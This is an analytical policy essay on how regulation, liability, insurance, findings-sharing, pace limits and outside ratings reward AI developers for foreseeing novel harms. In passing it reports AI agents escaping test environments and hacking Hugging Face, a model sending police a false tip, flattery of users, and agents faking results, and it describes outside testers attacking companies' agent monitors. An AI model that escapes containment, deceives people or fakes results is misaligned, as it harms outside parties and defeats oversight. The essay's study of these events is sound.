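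Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues suggest that signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and no retaliation against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. To meet a related requirement, a company can, among other things, assign an executive to monitor risk who is not also responsible for research or products. OpenAI's safety teams report to its research leadership, so the company would need a separate executive for this role or another way to justify its structure.

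CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the chapter to improve safety meaningfully if companies adopt it widely. Much depends on whether the AI Office's staff can tell a serious search for unexpected behaviour from a two-day exercise with a good report. The Commission has yet to show how strict it will be. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month, over their agents' hacks. The AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will do little to encourage companies to foresee harms from their own tests.

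### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

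According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers must explain whether and how they manage risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply by describing its existing methods, even if none of them can find new kinds of risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this light approach as a first step. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may act too late, so SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws. The paper recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen outside evaluation. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

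The law produced little evidence in its first major test. A state official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained why it might not meet the threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer, outside a test meant to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Investigators would usually need the information in a report to establish whether an incident meets these criteria, so Arnold and Llerena think companies should also report unexpected events and safety failures that hurt nobody.

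The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not have qualified either, since it injured no one and the model had misled the police, not Anthropic. Under the European Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

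New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments brought it close to SB 53 before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

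The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. This could help with novel harms, because an office can update its rules faster than a legislature can pass a law. But New York's definition of a critical incident is the same as California's.

### Do such rules set a floor or a ceiling?

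European and Californian rules have raised the minimum standard in at least one respect, since OpenAI put manipulation back on a list of risks in a document it wrote to comply with them. OpenAI kept its stricter voluntary framework for the most severe risks, so the legal standard has not simply replaced the company's own.

SB 53 could still discourage ambitious commitments. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so every promise carries legal risk. Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, has already accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Whoever is right, lawyers drafting future frameworks have a reason to promise less, for example by leaving out any commitment to look for unlisted hazards.

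A duty to report risk assessments can also discourage companies from doing them. California's SB 53 calls for summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to submit. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if their duty to report depends on it and no rule sets a minimum for it. They suggest minimum requirements, and reports that combine findings from several companies without naming the companies.

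California may add such requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended new legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

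### The tugboat without a radio

A law can impose only the duties its drafters thought of. Liability is more open-ended, because an injured person can sue over a harm that nobody had listed. A company that expects to pay for such harms has a reason to find them before they happen.

Negligence law generally requires a company to take reasonable care against harms that a reasonable company would have foreseen, and the carelessness of its rivals is not always an excuse. In March 1928, tugs towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast ran into a gale, and two barges sank. Several other tugs had heard a radio forecast and taken shelter. The tugs that lost their barges had no working receivers, and few owners supplied them. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand still held the tug owners responsible, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

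Hand later put the reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For an AI developer, the precaution might be three weeks of open-ended testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, conclude from the tugboat case that voluntary standards for managing AI risk may already carry weight in American courts. If so, a developer that ignored a sensible standard could lose a lawsuit even if every competitor ignored it too.

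The comparison is weaker for novel harms. Tug owners had always known about storms, and a radio was an obvious help. An injured person suing an AI company might have to show that a reasonable search would have found a harm nobody had described. Without good evidence that any search method finds real harms, the company's lawyers could easily dispute that claim.

Liability for foreseeable harm can also reward ignorance. If a company's researchers describe a harm in a memo and managers release the product anyway, the memo will be the best evidence against the company. American federal courts generally do not allow an injured person to prove negligence by pointing to a repair made after the accident, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. Warnings written before the accident generally have no such protection.

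Suppose a chatbot has a hidden fault that will do $100 million of damage. Finding it would cost $2 million and fixing it $30 million. Suppose also that courts always hold a developer liable if it knew of a fault, but only one time in five if it did not. A developer that looks for the fault and fixes it spends $32 million, while one that never looks can expect to pay $20 million. Looking is cheaper only if courts hold developers that did not know liable more than 32% of the time.

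The true threshold is higher, because a developer cannot know before searching that a fault exists. If only one search in ten finds a fault, the developer spends $20 million on searches and $30 million on repairs for each fault it finds. Searching would pay only if courts held developers liable more than half the time for faults they did not know about, even though the searches would save the public more than they cost.

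Courts can raise that share by asking what a careful search would have found, rather than what the company knew. The European Union's revised rules on defective products, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, take a similar approach. They cover software, and a manufacturer can escape liability for an undiscovered defect only if no one could have found it with the scientific knowledge of the time. But many countries will have to decide how this applies to chatbots, and the EU dropped a separate directive on liability for AI in early 2025.

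Liability works poorly for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. A 1957 American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the insurance available to it, which speeds up compensation but does not make an accident less harmful. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that it encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while procedures remained formally correct. Liability could encourage the same habit in AI companies if courts reward them for not knowing.

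### Insurance

Insurers can charge careful companies less, which rewards precautions before anyone is hurt. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers reduce premiums for firms with good defences and may refuse to cover firms without them. Owners of commercial buildings have installed new roofs to keep their premiums down. Kierans and colleagues report that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk beyond the legal minimum.

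Insurers know how often roofs leak because they have decades of claims. A novel harm has no claims history, so an insurer can only guess at a price or exclude the harm from the policy. If the insurer excludes it, the AI company bears the cost itself and so still has a reason to look for the harm, but the insurer has no reason to check whether the company looked.

Many firms also build on the same few models, so their losses can happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will see more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once a century it will owe $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year.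 Tomei and colleagues suggest passing some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. They accept that a sound market will need advances in law and science as well as insurance.

Insurers are therefore likely to reward precautions they understand well. They could ask on a standard questionnaire whether the company did open-ended testing, but an insurer without data on what such testing prevents would mostly have to take the answer on trust.

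### Sharing what developers find

A company gains more from searching for new kinds of harm if it can exchange its findings for those of its rivals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report risks, incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models, would go only to governments.

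Sharing findings only with contributors gives developers a reason to search. Suppose there are five undiscovered harms, each of which costs $5 million to find and would cost each of five developers $3 million. If every developer finds one and shares it, each spends $5 million and avoids $15 million of losses. If the findings are open to everyone, a developer that doesn't search loses only the $3 million from the harm it failed to find, so it does better than those that searched. If the findings go only to contributors, it loses all $15 million. Some developers would still be tempted to contribute a trivial finding, so somebody would have to judge whether each contribution was good enough.

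Existing arrangements fall short of this. Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, was limited to harms that had already happened. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but outsiders cannot see how much they share. California may pass incident reports on to other authorities, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

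In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some degree of sycophancy in nearly all the models it tested, including its own. A rival's testers work differently and have no stake in the release date, so they should be better at finding what the developer's own staff overlook. But these tests came too late to affect the models' release, and a company would be more reluctant to give a competitor access to an unreleased model.

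*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) looks at what companies will do when prevention fails. Preparing for a shared crisis helps everyone, but the company that prepares bears the cost, so each prepares too little. Companies also prefer vague plans, because precise ones would limit their freedom later. In experiments on climate cooperation, people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. Mengesha thinks AI developers are in a similar position, because they are unsure about both the danger and how others will respond.

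Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself, or psychological harm that builds up among vulnerable users. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

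To file a good plan, a company would have to think through harms outside its own framework. But the panel would come up with those harms, so any harm missing from its library would be missing from every company's plans. The proposal is also untried. The registry would probably work better if companies could add scenarios from their own near misses and earn credit for doing so.

Secrecy limits all these arrangements, because a description of an odd failure can reveal an unreleased product or give attackers ideas. Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety findings than companies sometimes suggest. It mainly targets agreements between rivals on prices, output or customers, and a warning about a shared fault need not include any of these. An agreement to delay products would be more likely to break the law.

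### Agreeing on a slower pace

Competition puts developers at a disadvantage if they do slow work, so they could protect that work by all slowing down together. In the race model, a team gains from carelessness because it can move faster, and a limit on pace would reduce that advantage. The limit would also give slow studies time to finish.

In September 2026, legislators and AI company staff, as well as company heads such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that legislators from California, New York and Illinois wanted an industry-wide agreement. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, according to Mission Local.

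OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

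(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would stop developers from going below a certain perplexity. Perplexity is a single number that a developer can calculate before turning a model into a product.

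Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer might, for instance, leave some kinds of text out of training so that its model predicts them badly. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks but not at predicting text.

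That last point is serious because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after the Hugging Face break-in. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, has blamed reinforcement learning for the incident. A limit could therefore slow the safer-looking part of development and speed up the part that worries people most. A combination of measures would be harder to evade, but also harder for developers to agree on.

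Even a perfect measure would not settle who takes part. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, notes that anyone can already download and change many models, a large number of them developed abroad. Companies in the same market also risk breaking competition law if they agree to hold back products. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers forbid competitive bidding, though the society argued that competition would make structures unsafe. A government could remove the legal risk by setting the limits itself or by exempting the agreement.

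### Foresight or its paperwork?

We can compare these incentives by asking how each would treat the two imaginary chatbot companies from the discussion of minimum compliance. One tests its chatbot only in short conversations and files a score of 99%. The other also discovers that its chatbot responds badly to distressed users late in long conversations, and fixes the problem.

| Incentive | What the second company gains | How the first could look equally good |
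|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Almost nothing, since the harm is not catastrophic | By describing its short tests accurately |
| European Code | A stronger record of open-ended testing | By holding a brief exercise and documenting it well |
| Liability | Fewer injured users to compensate | By having no record of the problem, unless courts ask what a careful search would have found |
| Insurance | A lower premium, if the insurer understands the test | By giving the right answers on a questionnaire |
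| Sharing among contributors | Its rivals' findings | By contributing something trivial |
| Limits on pace | Time to finish the work | By showing safeguards against listed risks |

Liability comes closest to rewarding foresight itself, if courts do not accept ignorance as an excuse. The second company gains because fewer people are hurt, however well it documents its work. But the reward comes late, and only if injured users can connect their injury to the chatbot. Sharing findings among companies that contribute their own rewards foresight sooner and covers even harms that would never reach a court, but it depends on rivals having findings worth trading.

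The American disclosure laws mostly reward paperwork. Those documents can still help a court, because a published framework shows what a company told the public it would look for. The European Code could reward either paperwork or foresight, depending on whether the AI Office asks companies what their open-ended testing found and what they changed as a result. A limit on the pace of development does not reward foresight, but it strengthens the other incentives by reducing what a company loses while it looks for new harms.

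## How can an outsider tell whether a company can anticipate new harms?

Insurers and regulators could reward foresight more reliably if they could recognise it. But they can't observe a harm that a company prevented, and published plans show only what a company intends to do. For example, xAI's safety framework committed it to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

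A year without accidents is weak evidence too. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 50% chance. An outsider who can't tell them apart and sees no incident at one of them for a year should raise the probability that it is the careful one from 50% to about 62%. If the careless company notices only half of its incidents, the probability rises only to about 52%.

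Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its biological weapons filters, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Companies may also know about incidents that the public does not. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that incidents related to the Hugging Face break-in had been happening internally for a while.

### What ratings measure

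In their December 2025 evaluation of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Because the researchers checked whether a framework described a process, and not whether the process was good, a company could set a danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

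Only a few of the criteria concern unfamiliar risks. Every company scored close to zero on the one for finding new kinds of risk. Two others measure whether a company keeps looking for risks after release and whether it adds what it finds to its analysis. Most companies scored 10% or less on these too. Meta did best, with 50% and 75%, because it described workshops and threat modelling that could lead it to add new risks. Cohere matched Meta's 50% for continuing to look, though its process mostly concerns security flaws. It still came last overall, which shows how little the total score depends on a search for new hazards.

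Companies can score well on many other criteria by writing in detail about known hazards. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against model theft with nearly three pages that named its encryption standards. A company could raise its total to 54% by copying the best passage on each subject from its rivals, but this would hardly help it find new kinds of risk before release, because no rival has a process for that worth copying.

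The researchers did their work at SaferAI, an organisation that had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses the American school scale, on which 4.0 is an A. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that an independent panel of experts graded the companies in the previous edition, and that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time. The table shows the July 2026 results overall and for three of the six areas.

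| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F | D |
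| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- |

Every company's grade for sharing information is at least as high as its grade for assessing risk. Companies may be better at sharing, but sharing is also the easiest area for graders to see. None of the six areas specifically covers finding unlisted hazards, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use.

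Ratings are better at catching broken or weakened promises, because reviewers can compare companies' current commitments with older, dated documents. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Reviewers with inside access

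Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The company's threshold for this is AI helping it make two years of progress in one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was still less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and found that Anthropic was less confident there. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

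METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

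"Less than a factor of two" is literally true of 1.97, but people who had only the public version could not see how close the figure was to the threshold, or that Anthropic itself had doubts. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

METR's staff had unusual access. Over eleven weeks they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on how Anthropic trains its models, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the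 evidence that METR found most informative. METR's only recourse, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.)

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a dispute that readers cannot fully check because of the redactions. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With that jump taken into account, the public test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left visible, so readers can check Ord's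 point but not this reply.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for training methods, but it applies less to a record of which dangers staff had raised and what the company did about them, so a review of foresight might need less redaction. However, all twelve company frameworks scored 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

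A review without redactions is not necessarily more thorough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. However, they worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had much less to reveal.

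METR's work on research speed also concerned a danger that Anthropic had already listed and given a threshold, so it tested how candidly the company reported on that danger, not whether it could spot an unlisted one. Two other METR exercises come closer to testing that. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both times METR reported new weaknesses.

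### Comparing old risk lists with later events

Outsiders could run another test without any company's permission. They would collect every dated version of each company's published risk lists and find the date of the first known incident for each kind of harm. They could then count how many harms each company had named beforehand and measure how long it took to recognise those that occurred.

The table applies this to three cases from 2025 and 2026. A strict reader accepts only an entry in the company's safety framework that describes the harm itself, while a generous reader accepts any published document and any category that could cover the harm.

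| Harm | First known date | Strict reading | Generous reading | Days until the company recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (OpenAI) | 25 April 2025 | Not named | Named in the Model Spec | 2 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | Not named, since no entry described test agents attacking an outside company | Named as cybersecurity since December 2023 | 9 |
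| Model sends police a false tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | Not named | Named as misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic rated in February 2026 | 72 |

The companies foresaw none of the three harms on the strict reading and all three on the generous one. A company can exploit the generous reading by publishing a long, vague list. If it lists "misuse, accidents, loss of control and harm to society", it names nearly everything that goes wrong without preparing for any of it.

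The researchers could correct for vagueness by mixing the real harms with invented ones that sound equally plausible, and asking readers which of them each list covers. The score would be

(share of real harms covered) − (share of invented harms covered)

Meteorologists use the same subtraction, called the Peirce skill score, to judge forecasts. With ten real and ten invented harms, a vague list that covers all twenty would score 100% − 100% = 0. A specific list that covers four real harms and one invented one would score 40% − 10% = 30%. The readers should not know which harms are real, which would also protect them from hindsight bias, though they would recognise a famous case such as the Hugging Face break-in. Ten harms of each type are also too few, because a list made without foresight would do at least as well as the specific one about one time in seven by chance.

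METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is a better sample, but it covers only one broad family of harms. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one kind of harm. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from summer 2026 at the same level of a scale for loss of control, although in one of them the model had manipulated people to get past security. The choice between counting them as one harm or three would change every company's score.

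Public databases need checking before anyone uses them for dates. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry on the escaped agents, includes a machine-written summary that mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the same page classifies the event as a possible future harm on the grounds that the article described no actual harm.

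How long a company seems to take to recognise a harm also depends on the start date chosen. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part in the Hugging Face break-in if we count from 11 July, but 68 days if we count from 13 May, when its agents sent suspicious files.

The number of days mostly reflects how visible a harm is. Hundreds of millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had started flattering users, whereas the false tip went to a spam folder. Comparing companies on the same kind of harm is fairer. Anthropic took more than six months to notice that a model had hacked outside systems in January 2026, far longer than OpenAI took on either count. But Anthropic found its case by searching old records, and a company that doesn't search won't discover its long delays. The researchers would need to publish each company's detection times together with how much it had searched.

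A company's own record does not show the harms it prevented. Researchers can partly solve this by using incidents from the whole industry. If one developer's chatbot harms users, researchers can check which other developers had already listed that harm and avoided it. The test still favours sudden, measurable harms, because these are easier both to list and to record as incidents. They are also the harms that pass Maynard's four filters.

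### Signs of foresight and how to fake them

A company that adds a hazard to its list before any law requires it is probably looking ahead. By this standard, OpenAI deserves credit for tracking persuasion in 2023, but not for bringing manipulation back in a document written for regulators in 2026. A company could appear to look ahead by adding hazards that its models are nowhere near causing, or ones that a draft law is about to require. Outsiders can check whether each new entry came with a test and a threshold, and whether the company kept them. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

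A company gives stronger evidence of foresight when it delays a release over a risk that was not on its list, because delay costs money. OpenAI's delay of Astra is not an example, since cybersecurity had been on its list for years. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests comes closer, but OpenAI had a sister model ready to sell. A company could also blame safety for a delay caused by a shortage of computing power, or hold back a model that few customers wanted. Outsiders can ask what the company changed during the delay.

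Publishing near misses is another good sign. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed in August, assuming it had not left out the worst. A company could publish its minor embarrassments and keep the serious ones secret. Outside researchers could estimate how much it withholds by finding incidents independently and checking how many the company had already published. If it had published eight out of ten, it probably publishes about 80% of the incidents that outsiders can find. The estimate would miss anything that left no trace outside the company.

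If a company is learning, outsiders who attack its monitoring systems should find fewer surprises each time. A company could fake this improvement by exposing only its best systems or by inviting lenient testers. METR's exercise at Anthropic covered only part of the company's monitoring, so a repeat would be more informative if METR chose which systems to test.

Before each release, a company could also give an outside body a sealed, dated list of its staff's worries, which the body would open a year later. This would protect product secrets while they mattered and prevent anyone from rewriting the list after an accident. The company could still pad the list with hundreds of vague worries, but readers could catch this by checking whether the list also seems to predict harms they made up.
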